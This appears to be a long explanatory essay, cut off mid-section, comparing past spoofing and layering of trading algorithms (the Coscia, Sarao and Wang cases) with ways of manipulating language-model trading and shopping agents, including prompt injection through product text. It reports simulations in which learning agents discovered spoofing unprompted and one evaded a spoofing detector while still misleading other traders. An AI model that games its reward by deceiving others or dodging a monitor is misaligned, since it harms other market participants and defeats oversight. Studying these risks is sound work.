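# Market manipulation of trading algorithms as a precedent for manipulating AI agents

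## How trading programs and language-model agents read a market

Market manipulation means giving other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price in order to trade with them on better terms. The practice is much older than computers, but many traders on electronic exchanges are programs. These programs react within fractions of a second, often by rules that a patient observer can work out. For about two decades, some traders have made money by feeding them misleading signals. Regulators and courts have documented in detail how a number of these schemes worked.

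Language-model agents, a different kind of program, have recently begun to buy and sell. In these agents, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) reads information, decides what to do and acts through software tools. During 2026 several brokers and payment companies opened their systems to such agents. Whether past manipulation of trading algorithms is a guide to the agents' weaknesses depends first on what information each kind of program receives.

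### The order book

An exchange keeps a list of all standing offers to buy and sell an asset, by price and quantity. This list is the order book. A very small one might look like this, with quantities in lots, the exchange's standard trading unit:

| Side | Price | Quantity (lots) |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 50 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 30 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 20 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 30 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 30 |
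| Buy | $9.98 | 40 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer will pay, here $10.00. The best offer is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $10.02, and the two-cent gap between them is the spread.

Every entry in the table is a limit order, an offer to trade a set quantity at a set price or better. Nobody is selling at $10.01, so a new limit order to buy 10 lots at that price would join the book as the best bid and wait. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately at the best prices available. A market order to buy 40 lots would take all 20 lots at $10.02 and another 20 at $10.03, leaving the best offer at $10.03. Large market orders move prices this way even if nobody learns anything new about the asset.

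Until a limit order trades, its owner can cancel it, usually at little or no cost. Honest traders need this freedom, especially market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell. In the example, a market maker might bid $10.00 and offer at $10.02, earning two cents per unit if both orders trade. But if only the buy order trades and the price then drops to $9.95, it loses five cents per unit, more than the spread it hoped to earn. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their quotes constantly, and they have a strong motive to predict where the price will go next.

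### Why programs treat standing orders as information

The book itself offers one basis for such a guess. If a great deal of buying interest faces very little selling interest, the next few market orders are more likely to use up the sellers than the buyers, and the price will tend to rise. Many programs condense this into a single number, the order-book imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the quantity on the buy side, and A (for "ask", another word for offer) is the quantity on the sell side. The imbalance ranges from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). In the table, each side holds 100 lots, so the imbalance is 0.

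The imbalance carries information. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) cites a large literature that uses it to predict the side of the next trade or the direction of the next price move. How much it reveals varies considerably between assets. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how imbalance related to price changes for five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012, counting the three best prices on each side. For Intel and Microsoft, whose spread was usually as narrow as the exchange allowed, a move from a balanced book to one with only buyers was associated with a price rise over the next second of about 0.35 and 0.48 of half the spread, respectively. For Apple, Amazon and Google, which had much wider spreads, the figure was about 0.03 or less. One day of old data cannot establish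 how large the effect is today, but it suggests that a program has more reason to watch the imbalance in some stocks than in others.

Now suppose someone adds a limit order to buy 300 lots at $9.98. The buy side grows to 400 lots, the sell side stays at 100, and the imbalance rises to 300/500 = 0.6. A program that relies on the formula will predict that the price will go up. But the order may come from a trader who wants to sell and who will cancel it before anyone can trade with it, so the imbalance can rise without any new demand for the asset.

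*TradeGauntlet*, a simulated market for testing controls on trading agents, shows what such a trader could gain. In one of its settings, the other participants' quotes move up by two ticks (a tick is the smallest step in price) whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.4. With one-cent ticks, the best bid in the example would rise from $10.00 to $10.02, and the owner of the 300 lots could sell at the higher price. Nandi and colleagues chose the threshold themselves, so the two-cent rise illustrates the mechanism but is not an estimate of how far a real market would move.

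A program's reaction also depends on which orders it counts. Fabre and Challet explain that the classic version of the formula uses only the quantities at the best bid and the best offer. In the example these are 30 and 20 lots, so the imbalance is 0.2 both before and after the large order arrives at $9.98, and a program using that formula would not react. The manipulator could post the 300 lots at $10.00 instead, but a large order at the best price may well trade, for instance with a program waiting to sell a big holding at once. Manipulators therefore mostly place their orders deeper in the book, close enough to affect the price but far enough away to keep the risk of a trade low.

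### Four tactics in brief

The order for 300 lots is an example of spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, so that others misread supply or demand. A US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015. Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices on one side of the book. It makes the interest look broader and may attract less notice than one very large order. Both definitions depend on intent because an order placed in good faith and later cancelled can look identical in the book.

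Quote stuffing means sending and cancelling a very large number of orders to slow or confuse the systems that process them. The harm comes from the number of orders, so the individual orders need not suggest anything about supply or demand.

In baiting, a manipulator learns how a program automatically responds to a certain transaction, then offers it that transaction to profit from the response. If a program raises its price after every purchase, however small, someone can make a few tiny purchases and then sell to it at the higher price. Unlike a spoofer, a baiter may be willing to complete every trade, which has made the legality of baiting much harder to settle.

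Spoofing and layering both rely on visible messages that the sender can withdraw with little penalty. These can be called non-binding signals. The standard example in finance is a cancellable order. Examples in ordinary commerce include a hotel booking with free cancellation and an enquiry from a supposed buyer.

### What a language-model agent reads

A conventional trading program takes in numbers in fixed fields and applies a formula or a trained statistical model to them. Messages outside those fields do not affect it. A language-model agent receives market information largely as text, and what that text contains depends on the tools its operator has connected it to.

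Some language-model agents see much the same data as older trading programs. In the experiments of Nandi and colleagues, two Claude models traded in sessions of 720 simulated seconds. Every 60 seconds the model received the order book, its own open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejected order, and it replied with new orders in a structured format. The simulator treated an unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market that also gave its agents information about dividends and interest rates. One agent, told only that it was a speculator who tried to profit from inefficiencies, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5% to get a value of $28 per share. It compared this with the market price of $29 and placed a limit order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50, with a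 written explanation.

Retail brokers offer a different selection. Robinhood, the US brokerage that has gone furthest in admitting agents, listed their tools on a help page, *Trading with your agent*, when agents could trade only shares. An agent could fetch real-time quotes for up to 20 stocks, look up positions and past orders, simulate an order to get warnings, and place or cancel an order. The list included no tool for reading the rest of the order book. An agent limited to those tools would not see the false order for 300 lots at $9.98, which could affect it only by moving the price it does see.

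The same agent may also draw on many other sources. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives sample requests that include building a portfolio from news and industry reports, and assessing a stock using news, recent quotes and "social sentiment", meaning the tone of posts on social media. An agent that shops reads product listings, prices, customer reviews and perhaps messages from sellers. Some of this information arrives through standard channels. AAIF's *how does agentic commerce work*, a guide from an industry foundation for agent standards, describes the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers. An agent can use it to request current product information from a merchant's catalogue, so the information comes from the party that wants to make the sale.

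Language models receive facts and instructions in the same form, so a product description can include an instruction to ignore cheaper alternatives. Prompt injection is the practice of placing text where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The order book has no close equivalent, because a trader can use an order to misrepresent their intentions but not to change a trading program's formula.

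Programmers usually write a conventional program's objective into its code, while a language-model agent takes its objective from instructions in ordinary language. Lopez-Lira found that the simulated traders followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira also suggests that many agents built on similar models may respond alike to the same conditions. If so, a trick that works on one might work on many others.

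Being slow may give language-model agents some accidental protection. Lopez-Lira ran the market in rounds because language models were too slow to handle orders in real time. According to Fabre and Challet, spoofing campaigns can last from milliseconds to seconds. An agent that looks at the book once a minute will miss most orders that appear and vanish within a second, though it may still trade at a price that faster programs have moved in response to them.

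Users can make a flexible agent behave much like a fixed rule by giving it specific instructions, which leave the language model to judge only the parts of the task they don't specify. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. In announcing a credit card for agents, Robinhood (2026) suggested telling an agent to buy a five-star dog toy for no more than $30. Anyone who can push the price down by 2%, or obtain enough five-star reviews, can roughly predict what an agent with such an instruction will do next.

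### Where agents can already trade and buy

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents on May 27, 2026. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside software, and they can spend only the money in a separate account. The service started with shares and has since added options and cryptocurrency, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that at the end of September the company offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents, and agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the figure may well include both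 data requests and trades.

eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents. Brokers differ over how much an agent may do alone. For its ready-made agents, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* gives approval of each trade as the default setting, but customers who connect an agent of their own can let it trade without confirmation. At Interactive Brokers, a large international broker, the client's AI can read positions, open orders and market data and can draft a trade, which the client must then submit. "Instructions never become orders automatically," states Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. IG Australia allowed even less when it connected ChatGPT to its platform in May: the AI could view positions but not trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. A human check of this kind can stop an obviously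 strange trade. It is less likely to help when the false signal has also misled the human, who often sees the same price and the agent's own summary of the reasons.

Shopping agents are at an earlier stage. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents, at first only for US subscribers to its ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Users review the items and the total before approving a purchase, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Robinhood's card is more permissive because its owner can set a spending limit and waive approval of individual purchases. Some retailers, including Amazon, have blocked shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

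Shoppers still make only modest use of AI agents. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cited an analysis in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and reported that only 23% of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them. The others have some reason for caution. When the card company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask, though no one had tried to cause these errors.

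Evidence of programs manipulating other programs goes back many years and includes trading records and court judgments, but most of what researchers know about deceiving language-model agents in a market comes from recent experiments in simulated marketplaces. How much of the older history applies to these agents?

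## Spoofing and layering: orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing has the fullest public record of any tactic used against trading programs. Several spoofers commissioned software or kept notes on what they were doing, and investigators later compared the software and notes with the trading data.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis, made spoofing a specific offence in 2010. Michael Coscia was the first trader to face criminal charges under the new law, and Navinder Sarao, who worked from his home in west London, was the second.

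### One spoofing cycle

A spoofer places one small order that they want filled and several large orders that they don't. The small order is priced slightly better for the spoofer than the current market. The large orders go on the opposite side of the book, making the price look as if it is about to move towards the small order.

Ripple (2017), the appeal judge in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, described one of Coscia's trades in copper futures, which are agreements to buy or sell copper at a set price on a later date. The exchange wrote $3.2755 per pound as 32755, and one tick was five units, or $0.0005 per pound.

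1. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price at that moment.
2. His software placed large orders to buy, first at 32740, then at 32745 and 32750. Demand seemed to be growing and moving up towards his offer.
3. Someone bought his five contracts at 32755.
4. The software then went into reverse and placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750.
5. On the other side it placed orders to sell 184 contracts in total, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Now supply seemed to be growing.
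6. Someone sold Coscia five contracts at 32750, and the software immediately cancelled the large orders.

This took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia sold at 32755 and bought at 32750, a gain of one tick on five contracts. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the gain was $62.50 before fees. At that rate, Coscia would have needed about 22,000 cycles to earn the $1.4 million he made in ten weeks, and Ripple put the number of repetitions in the tens of thousands.

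The order-book imbalance helps explain why anyone accepted these prices. When the large buy orders appeared, a program that used the imbalance to predict prices would have expected a rise, so 32755 would have looked cheap. A fraction of a second later, the large sell orders would have made the same program expect a fall, so selling at 32750 would have looked sensible. The program would have applied its formula correctly both times, but the formula is useful only while most orders in the book reflect a real willingness to trade.

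Spoofers risk having their orders filled before they can cancel them. Coscia's large orders were genuine offers that anyone could accept until his software cancelled them, and at times they exposed him to as much as $50 million of trades he did not want. He therefore needed a reliable way to withdraw them in time.

### Coscia's two programs

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified at trial that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms".

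The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three situations:

- a set time had passed, usually a number of milliseconds;
- another trader had filled part of a large order;
- the small order had traded in full.

Someone who really wanted to buy 50 contracts and had bought ten would normally leave the order for the other 40 in place. Coscia's software cancelled the rest after a partial fill like this. The rule about the small order is even harder to explain as innocent trading, because it cancelled the large orders as soon as they had helped fill the small order on the other side of the book.

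Coscia set no similar limits on the small orders. Lawyers for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, asked him about this difference before the trial. "That's just how it was programmed," he answered. He also told them that he had watched the screen for years and noticed more trading when one side of the book was much larger than the other. Whatever he meant by it, the observation fits the imbalance theory well.

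Coscia's main defence was that the large orders were real, because other traders could accept them and sometimes did. He also argued that the law was too vague, since high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to trade in large volumes, cancel 98% of their orders. Ripple answered that the offence depends on what a trader intends when placing the order. A stop-loss order, which sells a holding if the price falls to a certain level, may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the price gets there. Coscia wanted his large orders never to trade. The cancellation rules and statistics on how seldom the orders traded were evidence of that intention.

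A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014. After a seven-day trial a year later, the jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud. The judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison and two years of supervised release. In 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions and the sentence.

The evidence in this case clearly indicates that the targets were programs. Besides Park's remark about other algorithms, the court heard from traders at three firms that use them heavily. Anand Twells of Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with Coscia. Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies reported a loss of $10,000 in an hour. Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets gave a rougher estimate, "probably" in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Ripple's summary of the testimony, "algorithms were tricked by large orders". A full cycle took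 two-thirds of a second, which is hardly enough time for a person to read the order book, make a decision and trade.

Some traders later left the market altogether because of Coscia's activity, and people presumably made that decision. The exchange was anonymous, so the firms had not known who was trading against them, and investigators had to link the losses to Coscia through the user codes attached to each order.

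### Sarao's moving layers

Sarao traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $60,000 when the index is at 1,200. The E-mini is one of the most heavily traded financial products in the world, so moving its price takes far larger orders than Coscia used in copper.

In *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, the criminal complaint against Sarao, FBI agent LaBerta (2015) quoted emails in which Sarao asked for changes to his trading software. In June 2009 he asked for a "cancel if close" function, which would withdraw an order if the market price came near it. He also wanted to place several orders at different prices with one click, and to have an order withdrawn if too few other orders were ahead of it. By November he had a version that offered contracts for sale three, four, five and six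 price levels away from the best offer.

The program typically kept four to six sell orders in the book, each one tick from the next and for several hundred lots. The average order in a sample of market orders from the same market was seven lots. Whenever the price moved, the program moved all its orders by the same amount, which kept them near enough to be visible but too far away to trade. Traders could see the ten best prices on each side, and Sarao's orders were usually between the fourth and the eighth.

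At 10:22 a.m. Chicago time on April 27, 2010, when the best offer was $1,200.00, Sarao placed five sell orders totaling 2,700 lots, worth about $160 million. Over the next seven minutes, his program changed the orders 1,967 times, then cancelled them all without selling a single lot. By then the price was $1,192.00. Sarao repeated this 60 times that day and made about $821,000.

He earned this money with genuine orders. While the false sell orders were pushing the price down, he repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After he switched the program off and the price recovered, he did the opposite. An academic expert working with the investigators found that the price typically fell while the layers were in place and rebounded when they disappeared. The expert also compared the order book on sample days in April and May 2010. The average gap between buy and sell orders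 was about 500 lots when the program was off, but sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000 lots when it was on.

Another of Sarao's methods was a "back-of-queue" program, which placed large orders behind many others so that they were unlikely to trade. He also briefly displayed single orders for 2,000 lots. On March 3, 2014, he placed an order of this size to buy at $1,839.25, and within a fifth of a second offered 169 lots for sale one tick higher. After selling 20 lots, he cancelled the large order. Four seconds later he placed it again, sold the remaining 149 lots within one millisecond, and cancelled the large order about half a second after placing it.

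He gave the authorities a different account. When the German exchange Eurex questioned his trading in July 2010, he replied that his orders were "100% at risk, 100% of the time" and that he entered and deleted all of them by hand. He told British regulators much the same in 2014. He also complained that the real manipulators were other traders, whom he called "high frequency geeks".

The government did not distinguish between people and programs when it described Sarao's victims. According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted inducing "other market participants" to trade at prices, in quantities or at times they would not otherwise have chosen. Whoever bought the last 149 lots within a millisecond must have been using a program, although it may have been acting on a person's earlier instruction. But the layers often stood for many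 minutes, long enough for a person watching a screen to notice an unusual number of sellers and draw the wrong conclusion.

### The dispute over the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had already lost more than 300 points that day when it dropped another 600 in five minutes. Sarao had been active since the morning, and the order of events matters in judging whether he was to blame. The times below are Chicago times. The entry for 1:32 comes from a 2010 joint report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. The others come from LaBerta's affidavit.

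| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 am | Sarao's program places five sell orders of 600 lots each |
| 12:33 pm | Sarao begins adding sell orders of 188 or 289 lots |
| 1:13 pm | A sixth layer brings the total to 3,600 lots |
| 1:32 pm | A mutual fund company begins a very large sale of E-minis |
| 1:40 pm | Sarao's program cancels all the layers, none of which has traded |
| 1:42–1:47 pm | The Dow falls by 600 points |
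| Shortly after 1:45 pm | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices stop falling |
| 2:00 pm | Most shares have recovered |

When it sued Sarao, the CFTC (2015) claimed that he had contributed to an extreme order book imbalance, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Large figures support the first half of this claim. Sarao's layers made up between 20% and 29% of all E-mini sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Over the whole day, his orders accounted for more than half of volume of order changes in that market.

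The 2010 report, which did not mention Sarao, had found that a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in share prices. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As frightened participants traded more, the program sold more, even though few of them wanted to hold what they bought. A National Law Review commentary on the 2015 charges noted that the regulators had earlier treated the fund's sale as the main cause.

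The two accounts are partly compatible, since the report also described a market in which buyers were already scarce. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who gave evidence for the CFTC, concluded that the layering program contributed to the imbalances and market conditions that regulators say came before the crash, but he did not write that the program was necessary for the crash (FindKnowDo, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*).

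Economists who later reconstructed the day from detailed trading data went further, and thought Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the explanation given in 2010, that a sale was badly executed when traders were already nervous.

The timeline partly supports the doubters. The layers vanished two minutes before the steepest fall, and removing 3,600 lots of apparent supply should have eased the pressure on prices. Sarao kept placing the smaller false orders until 1:45, and hours of artificial selling pressure may already have driven buyers away. But his program ran for about 265 minutes on the day of the crash and for nearly 275 minutes on January 28, 2011, when he made a similar profit and the market did not collapse. His orders may have made a fragile market somewhat worse, but they cannot have caused a crash by themselves.

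Sarao's guilt did not depend on whether his orders moved the price, because spoofing is an offence either way. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted to illegal gains of at least $12.8 million. In the separate civil case, he agreed to give up about $12.9 million, pay a penalty of $25.7 million and never trade in those markets again. He also accepted the finding that he contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

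Sarao then helped the government find other spoofers, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that prosecutors had asked the judge to spare him more prison time because of his "extraordinary cooperation". He had explained video recordings of his trading to investigators and shown them how to recognise manipulation in the order book, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. His cooperation explains why he served less time than Coscia, who had made about a ninth as much money.

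### Layering in shares

The anti-spoofing law that prosecutors used in these two cases applies to futures. In share markets, authorities have mostly relied on older, broader rules against fraud and manipulation.

One of the main tests was *SEC v. Lek Securities*, filed in 2017 against Avalon FA, a foreign trading firm, and Lek Securities, the New York broker that connected Avalon to US exchanges. The SEC alleged that Avalon's traders placed several orders on one side of the book to move a share's price, traded on the other side, and then cancelled the first orders. It also accused Avalon of buying and selling shares to move the price of related options, which are contracts to buy or sell the shares later at a set price. The second scheme involved real trades, so it resembles baiting more than spoofing.

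Lek Securities and its chief executive settled before the trial. In November 2019 a jury found Avalon and two men who controlled it liable for both schemes. The jury could find that the defendants had manipulated the market without establishing whether the traders on the other side were people or programs. By also suing the broker, the SEC showed that a firm could face a lawsuit for giving manipulators access to the market.

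A later criminal case involved shares that few people trade. Xiaosong Wang, a trader in Massachusetts, and several partners placed relatively small orders to push a price down or up, traded much larger amounts on the other side, and then cancelled the small orders, according to the Department of Justice's *Securities Trader Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation Conspiracy*. Wang pleaded guilty in September 2024. A judge later sentenced him to 30 days in prison and ordered him to forfeit just over $1 million, according to the department's *Securities Trader Sentenced for Market Manipulation Conspiracy*.

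Coscia and Sarao used large false orders to help smaller real ones. Xiaosong Wang's group used small false orders to help larger real ones, and a more recent case with very detailed records shows why this can work.

### Small orders in thin markets

Mingran Wang, a day trader in California with a master's degree in computer science, also ran a hedge fund. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026). The scheme covered more than 150 American depositary receipts, which are US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. It earned him about $1.3 million, which he agreed to forfeit.

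He chose receipts that hardly anyone traded. Such a market may have only a few orders on each side and a wide gap between the best bid and the best offer. Even a small order placed inside that gap sets a new best price. In its complaint against him, the SEC (2026) gave an example from the receipts of Mabuchi Motor, a Japanese manufacturer.

On the morning of January 23, 2023, the best offer was $7.38. Wang offered 100 shares at $7.33 and cancelled the order four seconds later. He then offered 100 at $7.28, cancelled again, and kept lowering his price, mostly in steps of five cents. Within half a minute the best offer was $7.04, and the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer had fallen to $6.86. He left one last sell order open at $7.05. About ten minutes later he began buying through a different broker, in his wife's account. He bought 4,400 shares at $6.865 to $6.87, and only then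 cancelled the last sell order.

The next day he ran the scheme in reverse. His orders to buy, again for 100 shares each, raised the best bid from $6.65 to as much as $7.00. He sold all 4,400 shares at prices between $7.15 and $7.205 and made about $1,270. Wang's orders accounted for all trading in the security on both days.

Each of Wang's false orders was for about $700 of shares, while his purchases came to about $30,000. In the E-mini market, Sarao needed orders worth well over $100 million to unbalance the order book, because thousands of other lots were waiting on both sides. Wang instead changed the best price directly, and in a thin market a single order for 100 shares was enough. His orders added almost nothing to the total on either side of the book, so monitoring those totals would have given little warning.

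Wang knew he was doing something wrong. He wrote in his notes that the "most important thing is to hide", and he listed excuses he might give if anyone asked about his trades. He wrote that the worst outcome would probably be a financial penalty, but he faced up to five years in prison. The court set his sentencing for September 30, 2026. As of early December, no report of the sentence seems to have appeared.

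The SEC did not say who traded with Wang or whether they used programs, but some details suggest they did. Wang was willing to pay up to $7.05 for the Mabuchi shares, but he got them almost exactly at the midpoint of the best bid and offer, as one would expect if the seller calculated a price automatically from those quotes. The best offer also stood at $7.04 for a few seconds while Wang's order was at $7.08, so another seller had apparently lowered their offer in response to his. A quoting program could easily do this, but so could an attentive person.

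If the seller did use the midpoint, it only had to accept the quoted prices as a fair measure of value, without forming any view about supply and demand. Many people and programs do the same, including any language-model agent that receives quotes but not the rest of the order book. Wang's last sell order stayed in the market for 40 minutes, so even a slow agent that checked the price once a minute would have had ample time to see it and rely on it.

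## Which programs false orders mislead, and by how much

Spoofing is profitable only if other traders react to the false orders. The court cases prove that some did, but they reveal little about how strongly a typical program reacts, because nobody can observe how the price would have moved without those orders. To estimate this reaction, researchers build simulated markets, where they can run the same day with and without a spoofer. They also measure how real prices have moved after changes in the order book.

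### The spoofer's accounts

In a single cycle of spoofing, a trader can expect to gain roughly:

q × D − h × L − p × F

- q is the size of the genuine order, and D is how much the false orders improve its price per unit.
- h is the chance that someone trades with the false orders before the spoofer cancels them, and L is the resulting loss.
- p is the chance that the cycle leads to punishment, and F is the cost of the punishment.

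Suppose a spoofer sells 50 contracts and the false orders add $10 to the price of each, for a gain of $500. (Coscia made $12.50 per contract in the copper trade described above.) A 1% chance of losing $10,000 on the false orders costs $100 on average, which leaves $400. If the authorities catch one cycle in 10,000, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make the cycle unprofitable on average.

A 1 in 10,000 chance of detection per cycle adds up to an almost 90% chance of at least one detection over 22,000 cycles, roughly the number Coscia would have needed to earn his $1.4 million. Even so, a spoofer who makes $400 a cycle will on average collect $4 million before the first detection, so a fine below that amount would still leave a profit. The formula treats every punishment as a sum of money, but Coscia and Sarao also risked prison, which may deter people who would accept the risk of a fine.

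Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) developed a fuller mathematical model and used Nasdaq data to find the best strategy for a spoofer who weighs gains against penalties. One difficulty for spoofers is that D and h tend to rise together as the false orders move closer to the best price.

Fabre and Challet applied similar reasoning to real orders for bitcoin and ether on the Coinbase exchange. They trained a neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each new limit order, given the order's size and its distance from the best price. They then calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain from placing that order. By this measure, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The calculation ignores intent, so most of the traders who placed these orders may have been honest, but the figure suggests that a spoofer on such an exchange would have frequent opportunities.

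### Who loses when a spoofer arrives

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a stock market with 1,010 ordinary traders. Five hundred "value" traders compared the market price with their own estimates of the stock's worth. Another 500, which economists call zero-intelligence traders, placed bids and offers at random distances from such an estimate. Only the remaining ten read the order book, and they used the imbalance between buy and sell orders to predict the next price move.

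Byrd added one more trader, which bought shares and later sold them. In some runs it traded honestly. In others it posted false buy orders just below the best bid, waited for the price to rise, sold its shares and cancelled the orders. The table gives the average daily profit of each trader.

| Type of trader | With the honest trader | With the spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| The added trader | $517 | $48,627 |
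| The fastest imbalance trader | $1,985 | −$14,827 |
| Each of the other nine imbalance traders | −$1,654 | −$158,853 |
| Each of 500 value traders | −$30 | $531 |
| Each of 500 zero-intelligence traders | $55 | $2,261 |

Multiplying these averages by the number of traders gives a total loss of about $1.44 million a day for the ten imbalance traders. The spoofer kept only 3% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book. They had not tried to deceive anyone, but they were on the other side when the misled programs traded at bad prices.

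Byrd suggests that these traders gained because the imbalance traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. But the ten imbalance traders were already losing about $13,000 a day as a group in the honest runs, which gives this explanation little support. The dollar amounts should not be applied to real markets, because Byrd's programs kept trading however much they lost, while some of Coscia's victims noticed their losses and left.

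Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with a program that used reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward was the program's trading profit, less a small charge for every message to the exchange. The program could buy at once, post a buy order below the market price, cancel, sell or wait. It learned to spoof without being instructed to, and earned as much as $121,000 a day. A restricted version that could not post and cancel buy orders made about $400.

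The learning program earned most when its false orders were for 1,500 shares. With orders for 2,500 shares, its profit fell by half, although the slower imbalance traders' losses kept growing. It also suffered rare but very large losses, probably when someone traded with the false orders. The h × L term in the formula covers these losses.

In a final version, Byrd discouraged the agent from any sequence of actions that a separate detection program recognised as spoofing. The agent still made about $20,000 a day and seldom set off the detector. But the slower imbalance traders kept losing about $85,000 a day each, some fifty times as much as they had lost alongside the honest trader. The agent may have found a way to mislead them that the detector did not recognise.

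*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews this and similar experiments, including one in which a program learned to disguise spoofing as market making. It concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often". That fairly describes the simulations, but their designers set out to study spoofing and included traders who could be misled by it. How often a learning program would discover spoofing in a real market is still unknown.

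### Why traders keep reading the book

Byrd's imbalance traders could not change their strategy, but real firms can stop using the order book if it costs them too much. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) examined whether they would stop.

Wang and colleagues simulated markets with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each trader valued the asset a little differently and received imprecise information about its underlying value. Some followed a zero-intelligence strategy. Others were learners, who used recent orders to estimate how likely a bid or offer at each price was to trade, then chose the price with the best expected gain. The spoofer kept a large buy order one tick below the best bid. The researchers assumed it could react instantly to any change, so nobody traded with its false orders and h was zero.

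The researchers first looked for stable mixtures of strategies, in which no trader could do better by switching. Without a spoofer, most of these mixtures included traders who learned from the order book. Learning from the book was most attractive when there were many traders, the underlying value was steady and each trader's own information was poor. In two of the small markets, where the value was volatile and private information was fairly good, no traders used it.

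When Wang and colleagues added the spoofer and held all strategies fixed, prices rose and the learners' combined gains from trade fell by an average of 184 units in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. The traders who ignored the order book gained only 19 and 40, so most of what the learners lost was not gained by anyone else. Traders in this model value the asset differently, so distorted prices can prevent exchanges that would have benefited both sides.

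These losses are modest, at about 1% and 0.5% of the most that all the traders could have gained together. The spoofer gained even less. In a version where it bought before spoofing and sold afterwards, false orders raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller markets and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger ones. The gain per run was so small that even a small expected penalty would have outweighed it.

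Wang and colleagues then let the traders switch strategies in response to the spoofer. Fewer traders learned from the order book, but in most markets some still did, and total gains were higher than in markets with no learners. The traders had only eleven strategies to choose from, so a better one might have changed the outcome. The result may still explain why spoofing survives. A firm that knows some orders are false can still do better by reading the book than by ignoring it, and spoofers can keep deceiving firms as long as enough of them read it.

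### The effect of liquidity

The false orders raised prices more in the markets with 28 traders than in those with 65. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues kept the number of traders constant and varied liquidity, the ease with which people can trade large quantities without moving the price. Their market had 12 learners, 12 zero-intelligence traders, a spoofer and a market maker. They created nine levels of liquidity by changing how far apart the market maker placed its orders, and averaged the results over 40,000 runs.

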